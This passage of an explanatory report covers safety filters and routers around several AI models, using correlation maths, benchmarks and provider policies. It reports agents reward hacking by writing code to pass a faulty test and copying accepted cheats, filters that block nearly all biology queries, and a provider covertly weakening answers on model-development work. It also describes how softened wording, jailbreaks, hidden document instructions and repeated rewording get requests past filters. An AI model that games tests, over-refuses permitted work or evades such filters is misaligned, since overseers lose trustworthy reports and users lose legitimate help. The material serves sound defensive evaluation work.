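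The size of the hindsight effect varies widely between tests, although its direction is more consistent. Bhatti and Vaddina examined seven collections of safety results, three of which met the standard they had set in advance. In two-model pools, new categories raised the advantage of hindsight from 0.3 to 4.5 points on the HELM requests, but only from 0.4 to 0.8 points on SORRY-Bench and from 0.02 to 0.5 points on AIR-Bench, where the researchers had predicted at least two points. Even the HELM result depends heavily on one category, copyright, which accounts for 100 of the 393 requests. Without it, the difference between new categories and random division fell from about four points to one.

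The results also depend on the judge. The two judges disagreed on 17% of answers, and swapping one for the other changed which model was rated safest. With the GPT judge alone, the 11.3-point advantage of hindsight in the 44-model pool fell to 1.2 points, and the router did no better than the model chosen beforehand. In two-model pools, the effect was similar under both judges. The advice to choose the comparison model beforehand is therefore sound, but a company shouldn't expect the percentages in the table to apply to its own models.

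The criticism also leaves the accuracy results of Li and colleagues largely intact. Bhatti and Vaddina checked that benchmark's released data and found that choosing the single model in hindsight gave it no advantage in the full pool of 20 models, because the same model was the best choice before and after the test.

### From benchmarks to company traffic

All 393 requests in the main experiment asked for something harmful, while an insurer's customers mostly ask about claims. If one customer request in 10,000 were harmful, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones. The router's 3.1-percentage-point advantage in the 44-model pool would then prevent about three harmful answers, and its 0.7-point advantage with two models would prevent fewer than one.

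Unnecessary refusals could affect many more people. If a typical model refused 1% of ordinary requests and the lowest-harm model refused 1.62%, the second would turn away about 6,200 more harmless requests in the same million. The difference in practice could be much smaller, because the 1.62% comes from test questions written to sound dangerous. One harmful answer can also do more damage than thousands of refusals, so a company can't choose a model from these counts alone. But they show why it needs to know how often it receives harmful requests before it pays for a safety router.

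The HELM requests are also in English and mostly single messages. The experiment drew its small pools at random from models of very different quality, whereas a company would normally choose its two or three models more carefully, leaving less for a router to improve. A judge that looks for dangerous content would pass the letter that wrongly refused the burst-pipe claim, so low harm on these tests is no evidence that a router handles claims well.

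Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a November 2026 post about its own router, advises customers to evaluate cost and quality on their own workload. That evaluation should also measure harm. A company could take several months of past requests, add harmful ones suited to its business, and send every request to each model in the pool. It would then use the earlier months to choose the router's settings and the single model to compare the router with, and use the later months to test both. Leaving one category of harmful requests out of the earlier data would show how the router handles a category that wasn't used to choose its settings.

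For each request, staff should record which model the router chose, whether that model's answer was harmful or an unnecessary refusal, and what the single model would have done. They can then calculate what share of requests was diverted and how much extra harm resulted. They should also read the diverted cases that went wrong. People can manipulate routing decisions, so the company should test every model in the pool as if any request might reach it.

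## Safety filters around several models: calculations and tests

If any request might reach any model, a company can put one safety filter in front of all the models. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests prevents 90% of harmful answers only if the models would answer the missed requests no more often than the caught ones. Recent tests suggest that they would answer the missed requests more often.

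### An invented system with two models

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 95% of harmful requests reach a small model that complies with 3% of them, and 5% reach a frontier model that complies with 0.5%. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how many harmful requests each model receives:

$$0.95 \times 3\% + 0.05 \times 0.5\% = 2.875\%$$

The small model accounts for nearly all of this. If the frontier model never complied, the rate would fall only to 2.85%, while halving the small model's rate would lower it to 1.45%. The weights are shares of harmful requests, which can differ from shares of all traffic, especially if people learn to word requests so that they go to the weaker model. Each model's rate also has to be measured on the kinds of request that the router sends it. A fixed random mix of models can't be safer than its safest model, but Bhatti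 and Vaddina point out that a router that chooses a model for each request can be.

Adding a shared filter that catches 90% of harmful requests would lower the rate from 2.875% to about 0.29% if the filter and the models fail independently. But the 10% of harmful requests that the filter misses could include every request the models would answer, in which case it would prevent nothing. It could also catch all of those requests and lower the rate to zero. A 90% catch rate alone is therefore compatible with any rate from 0% to 2.875%.

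For the cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two safeguards fail on the same request:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = ab + \rho\, s_a s_b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two failure rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent. $s_a$ is $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, which measures how much the first safeguard's result varies from request to request, and $s_b$ is the same measure for the second. The first safeguard can be the models' own refusals, with a failure rate of 2.875%, and the second can be the filter, with a failure rate of 10%. A fairly weak correlation of 0.2 then gives a harm rate of 1.29%, more than four times the rate for independent failures. At a correlation of about 0.52, the highest these two failure rates allow, the filter makes no difference.

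False alarms, in which a filter stops something harmless, add up along a chain. If five checks each stop 1% of harmless tasks independently, together they stop 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If all five always stopped the same tasks, the total would stay at 1%. Layers are attractive because a harmful task must also get past all five checks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares layered AI safety with practice in the nuclear industry, gives an example of five techniques that each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail at once is one in ten billion. If the techniques tend to fail together, the true chance could be far higher.

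### Filters that miss what the model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the most direct test of independence. Karne prepared 647 harmful requests in three wordings: an indirect one that only implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one. Karne sent each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 requests in the blunt wording, 71 in the direct wording and 340 in the indirect wording. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer form, 86% drew at least one answer that two separate graders both rated harmful, so the softer wording had not simply made the requests harmless.

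Karne then ran four open-weight filters on the same requests, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the results for the direct wording, and its last two columns are calculated from the percentages Karne reports.

| Filter | Caught, of all 647 requests | Caught, of the 71 answered | Answered requests missed if failures were independent | Answered requests actually missed |
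|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 35% | 16 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 69% | 8 | 22 |
| WildGuard | 88% | 73% | 9 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 39% | 18 | 43 |

Every filter missed two to three times as many answered requests as expected under independence. If the invented filter behaved like Qwen3Guard, it would miss 31% of the requests the models would answer, and the harm rate would fall from 2.875% to about 0.89%. It would still prevent more than two-thirds of the harmful answers, but three times as many would remain as in the simple calculation.

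The filters did worse on indirect wording, catching between 4% and 55% of the requests that Gemma answered. Even when each filter could flag 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, the filters on average passed more than a third of the 344 requests.

The likely reason is that both the model and the filters treat blunt language as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne kept the text of indirect requests the same but changed Qwen3Guard's internal state in the way that blunter wording normally does. The share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Training can correct much of this. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89% of answered requests that were not in its training data, up from 24%.

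These filters read only the request, so a filter on the answer might catch some of what they missed. The proportion of indirect requests in real traffic is also unknown. But the main results held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, and politer wording was enough to produce the pattern, even without a skilled attacker.

A company can also mistakenly credit its filter with the model's refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested the filter WildGuard with two models and recorded whether the filter or the model stopped each refused request. The filter's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the model and on what the filter read. Staff who record only that the system refused would not know which component to keep.

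### Adding a second filter, or a seventh

Adding filters helps less than you would expect from their separate catch rates. The best single filter in Karne's study let through 153 of the 344 softened requests, and the best pair let through 108. The pair also flagged more harmless prompts (1.8% instead of 1%). When Karne allowed the single filter the same number of false alarms, it let through 116 of the softened requests. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two filters missed the same requests more often than independent filters would.

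Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. They attacked it with a program that repeatedly rewrote prompts, taking the safeguards into account. Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. A dedicated filter model cut this to 3%, while none of the other six safeguards brought it below 65%. All seven together cut it to 2%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the filter model.

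Results for the other six safeguards combined show why a company should test the whole arrangement. Alotaibi and Ahmed first estimated how often attacks on the combination would succeed by counting the harmful tasks that got past every safeguard when they attacked each one separately. The estimate was 47%, but when they tested the combination, 57% of attacks succeeded. The estimate for false alarms was also too low. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8, adding the filter model raised this to 26, and all seven safeguards together refused 83. Of those 83, 23 were prompts that no single safeguard had refused. Combining safeguards can cause such refusals because some of them rewrite the prompt or add instructions to it.

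Two filters can fail on similar tasks without working in the same way. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model succeeded on much the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Some harmful tasks are easier to get out of a given model, and this explained about 70% of the overlap. Switching filter vendors would not change that part of the problem. The percentages come from tests of an old seven-billion-parameter model with one kind of attack. A second kind got past the filter model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first.

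### Models that check each other

A company that already has several models could use them to check one another's work. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) supports this by arguing that models trained by different groups or by different methods are more likely to fail independently.

Tests of knowledge and mathematics suggest that choosing a checker from another provider helps a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the overlap between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. No vote or router that picks one of the models' answers can get such a problem right. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for pairs from the same provider and 0.46 for pairs from different providers. On a harder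 set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models reached 84% accuracy, below the best single model's 91%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Errors can be even more alike when one model is derived from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on over 99% of such questions, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

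In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), however, five models searched security logs for signs of an attack, and their false alarms rarely overlapped. Acting only when two models agree could remove many false alarms in that kind of work, but it would also miss any real attack that only one model found. None of these tests covered harmful requests, so a company would have to check how far its own models' mistakes overlap.

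### Cheating that spreads between agents

In a chain, one agent's failure can also cause the next one's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions required agents to report such a problem and forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Writing such code is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

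Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated when the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. If agents acted independently, the chance that two in a row both cheat would be 0.5% (7% × 7%). If the second cheats 94% of the time after the first has cheated, the chance is 6.6%. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from experiments with slightly different instructions, but it shows how much assuming independence can underestimate the risk.

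Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that read it then cheated. Some of them may have cheated anyway, since 0% to 44% of agents in other experiments cheated with nothing in the record, depending on their instructions. A comparison that changed only the record gives clearer evidence. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%.

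A filter that stops a bad output from reaching a customer may therefore still leave a problem if other agents can read that output. Deleting the rejected work might help, but Vaid leaves that for future research. Warnings worked better when they came early. A chat message from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label, but 82% still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

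How well this carries over to mixed systems is uncertain. Each live team used a single model, and most runs used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open-weight models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One resistant model might interrupt the spread along a chain, but relying on that would be risky, because another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages are weak evidence about insurance claims.

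### Catch rates and false alarms

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. Some were specialised filters, open and commercial, and others were general models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to act as filters. On plainly harmful and plainly harmless text, the best of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful items with similarly few false alarms, and the specialised filters were about five times faster. On jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past safety measures, the typical general model caught more in three of four test sets and raised fewer false alarms. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads.

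The 1,400 requests in the main test leave out borderline cases, and only 300 of them are harmless. A filter that flagged none of the 300 could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. Results on other collections are much less flattering. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports these averages over several sets of test items:

| Filter | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
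| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 18.2% | 32.9% |

Whether a filter blocks too little or too much can depend on the test, so a company can't judge it from one published table. ShieldGemma 9B flagged little and missed half the harmful items here. But *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 filters on prompts, written reasoning and final answers, lists the ShieldGemma family among those that blocked far too much harmless content.

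A model can also get a high safety score by flagging almost everything. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a small general model scored 80 out of 100 for safety but only 34.5 for usefulness, because it treated many harmless requests as harmful.

With 100 harmful requests in a million, as assumed earlier, a filter that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Measurements on ordinary traffic suggest that a general filter may flag more than 1% of harmless requests. The versions of *PGuard* (2026), a filter that developers attach to a particular model, stopped between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text requests on average. Narrow filters can do better. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes one that only blocks attempts to reach data a user has no right to see. It stopped none of 1,732 simulated harmless requests, which puts its true false-positive rate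 below about 0.22%.

### Cost, delay and SafeRoute

Checking every step with a frontier model would defeat much of the purpose of using small ones. Waibl and colleagues found that closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised filters for detecting jailbreaks. Checks also delay the task. Five checks of 100 milliseconds each add half a second, while five checks of three seconds each add 15 seconds.

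Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, reduced the computation needed for filtering by routing cases between a small filter, Llama-Guard-3-1B, and a larger one, Llama-Guard-3-8B. They ran both filters on labelled examples and marked an example as hard if only the larger filter got it right. They then trained a small program to predict that mark from the small filter's internal state. In use, the small filter reads every case, and the larger filter decides the cases that the program rates as hard.

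The table gives the results. The F1 score, scaled here from 0 to 100, is high only if a filter catches most harmful text and most of the text it flags is harmful.

| | Small filter only | SafeRoute | Larger filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six test sets | 67.2 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| Share of cases the larger filter decides | 0% | 19.7% | 100% |
| Time for one set of 1,699 prompts | 11 seconds | 25 seconds | 51 seconds |
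| Harmful prompts caught in that set | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| Flags in that set that were correct | 82% | 93% | 93% |

SafeRoute performed as well as the larger filter and took about half as long. On the 1,699 prompts, its improvement over the small filter came from fewer false alarms. It caught slightly fewer harmful prompts than the small filter alone, because the larger filter was more lenient. When Lee and colleagues used IBM's Granite Guardian as the larger filter, SafeRoute caught 87% of the harmful prompts. A company therefore needs to know what kind of mistake its larger filter corrects before sending it the hard cases.

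The method also misses any harmful request that the small filter passes and the program rates as easy. A better larger filter would not help, because it would never receive the request. The program was far from perfect at spotting hard cases, and Lee and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how well its training examples cover them. A company could estimate how often the method misses harmful requests this way by also sending a random sample of the "easy" cases to the larger filter.

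### Specialised filters, unfamiliar requests and other languages

Another approach is to divide the work by type of danger. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five small filters unless it rates the conversation as safe. The filters cover agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks.

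On data like its training data, RouteGuard separated safe from unsafe conversations about as well as the best single filter, with both at 89% accuracy. Its main advantage was in naming the type of violation, where it did much better for some types. The specialist for agents' actions had an F1 score of 94 on that task, compared with 81 for a single filter of the same size and 83 for one more than ten times larger. Agents' actions differ from ordinary harmful text, so they may be the best place for a company to start using a specialised filter. The design also lets developers add a specialist for a new danger without retraining the old ones.

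To test unfamiliar requests, Mo and colleagues held back two sources of data, and every system did worse on them. The F1 score for finding unsafe conversations fell from 91 to 37 for Qwen3Guard-8B, from 90 to 66 for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 91 to 66 for RouteGuard. Part of the fall comes from harmful text being rarer in the new sources, which lowers F1 even for an equally good filter. About 13% of the text in these sources is harmful, by Lee and colleagues' counts for the original versions, compared with roughly half of the whole benchmark. This difference can't explain why Qwen3Guard-8B fell so much further than the others on the same data. Safety routers also did worse on new kinds of request, so filters seem to share this weakness.

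Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Three models from different providers labelled every conversation, and people reviewed only those on which the models disagreed. If all three models made the same mistake, the wrong label would have stayed, and a filter that made the same mistake would have been marked correct.

An unfamiliar prompt can also cause a filter to answer the prompt instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that two filters did this with harmful prompts in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Software around a filter should accept only the expected labels, treat anything else as an error and never pass the filter's text to a user.

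There is less evidence about other languages. Waibl and colleagues included translations into less widely used languages among their 13 jailbreak techniques, but 74 translations failed quality checks even after five attempts, which shows how hard such tests are to build. Mo and colleagues note that their test did not cover new languages. An insurer with customers who write in Polish or Tamil would need to test its filter on both harmful and harmless messages in those languages.

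### First input, each step, final output or whole task

A company also has to decide what text the filter receives.

| What the filter reads | What it is good at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The first input | Stopping openly harmful requests before any model runs | Instructions hidden in documents that an agent opens later |
| Each step | Stopping a dangerous action before it happens | A purpose spread over several steps |
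| The final output | Keeping dangerous text or private data from leaving the system | Actions that agents have already taken |
| The whole task | Comparing the steps with each other and with the original request | Harm done before the check runs |

The *BACGUARD* experiments show why checking inputs isn't enough. Fixed rules applied to requests stopped every tested attack that was visible in the request but missed a case in which an application's response leaked data. A language model that inspected the response caught the leak.

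Checking only results has the opposite problem. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a Llama 3.1 agent under one kind of pressure attempted a forbidden action in 82% of cases, but the action took effect in only 41% of cases because other controls blocked the remaining attempts. Somebody who looked only at outcomes would miss half the attempts and have no warning of what the agent might do if a control failed.

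Filters that read individual steps also struggle because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the danger of a hidden instruction lies in its source and authority, which the words alone don't reveal. Filters trained on the words therefore learn superficial signs. In research the paper cites, a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gives three filters only the proposed action and a fourth the full situation as well. It treats the fourth as an upper limit on what monitoring could achieve.

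The home insurer's assistant shows how a purpose can get lost between steps. Suppose a thief has broken into a customer's email account and sends four messages over two days. The first asks when the insurer will pay the claim. The second gives a new phone number and email address, and the third a new bank account. The fourth asks for quick payment because the family is living in a hotel. Each message passes through the same three models as the burst-pipe email.

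A filter on the first input receives an ordinary question. A filter on each step gets four requests like those real customers make every day, and a filter on the final output gets a polite letter confirming a payment. Only a check that receives all four messages could flag that someone replaced the customer's contact details and bank account just before a payment, which would keep the confirmation from reaching the real customer. Even this check couldn't be certain, because a family that has moved into a hotel may have good reasons for every change, so the right response would be to call the old phone number.

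A whole-task check also has drawbacks. It reads more text, gathers more private information in one place, and may give too much weight to long earlier passages, a problem that Xue and colleagues describe for routers. It is also useful only if it runs before the payment. A reasonable compromise is to use filters that need little computation on every step and save the whole-task check for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying or refusing a claim. The whole-task check could also have found the missing word "burst" if it had been instructed to compare the letter with the customer's first email.

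Using recorded runs, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated the effect of moving a task to another model whenever the first one recognised a hidden malicious instruction. An attacker who chose the wording carefully could lower GPT-5.4's recognition rate by 19.6 percentage points. Whether the lower rate raised or reduced the estimated harm depended on the fallback model. If the fallback handles such tasks worse than the first model does, moving a task when it is flagged makes things worse, so a company should test its fallback model specifically on flagged tasks.

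### One shared filter or a filter for each model

A shared filter applies the same rules whichever model the router picks, and staff have only one filter to test and update. It also covers models with little safety training of their own, such as the insurer's student model. If the filter reads only the text, its catch rate needn't change when the company changes its models. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the dedicated filter model blocked 96% to 98% of harmful prompts with both of the models it protected.

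A filter can keep the same catch rate after a model is replaced and still protect less, because the new model may answer indirect requests that the old one refused, and filters miss indirect requests most often. If all the models share a filter, anyone who finds a wording that gets past it can use that wording against every model. Separate filters would reduce that risk, but probably not by much, because the pairs of filters in Karne's study often missed the same requests.

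Filters fitted to each model can use information that a shared filter lacks. Some read the model's internal state, which might reveal more than the text does, but results so far are mixed. Karne's three monitors of this kind caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while three of the four text filters caught more. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one such monitor blocked none of the rewritten attack prompts on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2, so a company would have to test it on each model. *PGuard* has versions for different models. One wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, and others flagged 14% to 15%. Companies can't build monitors that read the internal state of closed models, because providers don't give customers access to it.

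Supporters of fitted filters can answer that models do different jobs and so fail in different ways. For example, the insurer needs to check that the student model's label matches the claim, and a filter for dangerous text can't do that. This is a good reason to fit checks to the task rather than to the model, because the same check would still be useful if the insurer replaced the student with another model.

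None of these experiments compares a shared filter with separate filters for each model on the same traffic. On the available evidence, a shared text filter is the better starting point, with extra checks for particular tasks and for actions that are hard to undo. Giving every model its own general-purpose filter would multiply the testing and the false alarms, and the benefit is uncertain.

Before relying on a shared filter, the company should test how much protection the filter adds to the company's own models. Staff can switch the filter off, send every model harmful requests in both blunt and indirect wording, and keep the requests that get a harmful answer. They can then measure the filter's catch rate on those requests, weighted by where the router would send them, and use that figure in the calculation instead of the advertised 90%. They should repeat the test whenever a model joins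 the pool.

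## What model providers check and reroute: the published practice

A company that puts a shared filter in front of its models is usually adding to checks that providers already run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all screen requests to their most capable models, and sometimes a different model answers than the one the customer chose. The providers' help pages and developer guides are good evidence of which requests they block or reroute and what they tell the customer, but weaker evidence of how well the filters work, because they include few error rates.

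### Anthropic's filters and fallback models

Anthropic sells its most capable generally available models under the name Fable, with the less capable Opus models a step below. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, filters check every request to a Fable model for four kinds of content:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware
- biology that could help with either medicines or weapons
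- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models
- attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, which somebody could use to train a student model

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract reasoning but may rerun other flagged requests on an Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes related filters for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The table shows which model answers after a fallback.

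| Kind of request | Sent to Fable | Sent to Opus 5.5 | Sent to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible military use | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 (no fallback) |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 (no fallback) |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The differences reflect what each model can do. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk, so it added no biology fallback. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it filters similar to Fable's.

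Anthropic picks a fallback model whose answer, if it gives one, would be less useful to an attacker. The safety router that Bhatti and Vaddina tested instead tries to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Anthropic's approach makes sense for weapons and malware, where the danger grows with the model's ability. But the fallback model may not be better at other things, such as ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document.

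The filters also cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. Suppose a customer of the home insurer claims for mould damage and attaches a laboratory report on the toxins in her walls. An employee types only "summarise this claim", but the filter also checks the report, which could trigger a switch. An attacker could deliberately put exploit code on a web page to switch any agent that reads it from Fable to Opus 4.8. This is a possibility, not a reported attack, but it is another reason to test the fallback model.

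In Anthropic's own apps, automatic switching is on by default. The user gets a notice, and the app labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, but the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger another switch. If the user has turned the feature off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model. Opus also has its own filters and may block the request too.

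### What an API customer receives

Through the API, Anthropic doesn't switch models unless the customer has set up a fallback. Without one, according to Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, the API returns status code 200, the web's standard code for a successful request, with a stop reason of "refusal". Software that checks only for error codes could therefore treat a blocked request as finished work. In the burst-pipe example, the assistant might pass an empty form to the next model.

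The API returns the same stop reason for a block by a filter and a refusal by the model itself, but it can also return details that name the filter. A company that saves those details can count the two separately, but the count would be incomplete because the details are sometimes missing.

To get a fallback, the customer must add an instruction to every call that names the model to try next, because there is no account-wide setting. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code for retry buttons and for the steps after a tool call often builds separate requests and can leave the instruction out. Subagents' calls need it too. Only the agent whose request the filter stopped moves to the fallback model, so one task can end with some agents on Fable and others on Opus, even though the company chose Fable for all of them.

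Two models can write one reply. If a filter stops Fable partway through an answer that the customer is already receiving, Anthropic can keep the first part and have Opus continue from there. The main model field in the response then names only Opus, but a separate usage record lists each attempt. The guide recommends relying on that record because replies in later turns that go straight to the fallback model carry no marker.

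Losing cached text discourages AT&T's router from switching models, but that loss costs less after a fallback from Fable. Storing a conversation for a new model normally costs at least 1.25 times the basic input price, while Anthropic charges 0.1 times the basic price after such a fallback. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens at $5 per million, that is 5 cents instead of about 63, so a company has little financial reason to leave the fallback off.

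Anthropic has also started charging for some blocked requests. In June 2026, customers paid nothing for a request that a filter stopped before any output. According to its current help page, Anthropic now charges for such requests if the biology, distillation or frontier-development filters stopped them, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of rewordings to find one that passes these filters now pays for each blocked attempt. Legitimate customers also pay when these filters wrongly flag their requests, though Anthropic reports that they have the lowest false-positive rates of all its filters.

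Developers who copied the June guide should check which fallback model their code specifies. In June, the automatic feature could only move requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but the help pages now list Opus 5 as the fallback for biology.

### The hidden limit of June 2026

Anthropic now announces every switch, partly because of a dispute in the week it released Fable 5. The model's system card, a 319-page document on its tests and safeguards, described a limit on requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would answer these requests itself rather than hand them to another model. But Anthropic would make the answers less effective, for example by changing the prompt or using steering vectors, which alter a model's internal state while it runs. The card disclosed this practice,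 but Anthropic would not tell users when it was limiting their requests.

Anthropic gave reasons for both the limit and hiding it. It said that recent models can speed up the development of their successors, and that its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule technically would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

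The argument for hiding the safeguards was that people can probe visible ones. Someone who is notified each time a request is blocked can reword the request until the notices stop, so a visible filter has to be robust, and building one takes time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that invisible safeguards could be narrower, and that this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

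The main objection is in the title of a post that the programmer Willison (2026) shared on 10 June, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. An engineer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the problem was hard, the prompt was bad or Anthropic had weakened the model. The damage could spread further in a company that uses several models, because a router trained on the quality of past answers would learn that Fable was bad at this work, and the next model in a chain would build on the weakened answer. The company could not detect this from the model name in its logs, which would be correct. Few requests were affected on average, but they would have been concentrated among people who build language models.

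By 11 June Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. The limit remained. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals.

For overseeing several models, an announced switch is clearly better than a hidden limit. Customers can reword a request, choose another model or complain only if they know the request was affected, and they can't reliably test for a limit they haven't been told about. The announced switch is better even though Anthropic's argument about probing was serious and visible filters may well stop more legitimate work than the hidden limit did.

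### Fewer biology fallbacks from August

False alarms were a large problem in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic wanted to release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise filter. Precise filtering is difficult in biology because the same work can serve helpful or harmful purposes. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure.

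Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, consulting internal and external experts, and retraining the filter on new examples produced from the rules. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development.

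The 85% reduction means that about 15 of every 100 biology requests that used to trigger a fallback still would. This is more convenient for users, but it doesn't show whether the filter misses more dangerous requests than before. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't give a catch rate. Karne's results for other filters suggest that a catch rate should also cover indirectly worded requests.

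The update also changed which model answered some customers' requests, even though those customers had changed nothing. A health insurer that used Fable to explain blood tests might have received many of its answers from Opus in July and from Fable in late August. The answers probably improved, because Fable is the more capable model, but the insurer's July evaluations would have covered a different mix of models.

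### The same model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude models through their own cloud services. Anthropic's own apps and API received the new biology filter on 6 August, with the other services "to follow". The help page still has that wording, although it gives billing details as of September. It may be out of date, so a company would have to ask its cloud supplier whether it has the filter. Automatic fallback was also unevenly available, according to the June guide by Bricken and colleagues.

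| Way to reach Fable 5 | Automatic fallback in June 2026 | New biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | On by default | 6 August |
| Anthropic's own API | Available if the customer sets it on each call | 6 August |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Available if the customer sets it on each call | Later |
| Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry | Only through software on the customer's side | Later |

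Large companies often use more than one of these routes. One team may have an account with Anthropic while another buys Claude through Amazon because the company already has a contract there. Suppose both teams send the same 10,000 health questions to Fable 5, and the old filter would flag 1,000 of them. If the 85% figure holds for these questions, the new filter would flag about 150. Until the update reached Amazon, the two teams would get different treatment for about 850 of the questions.

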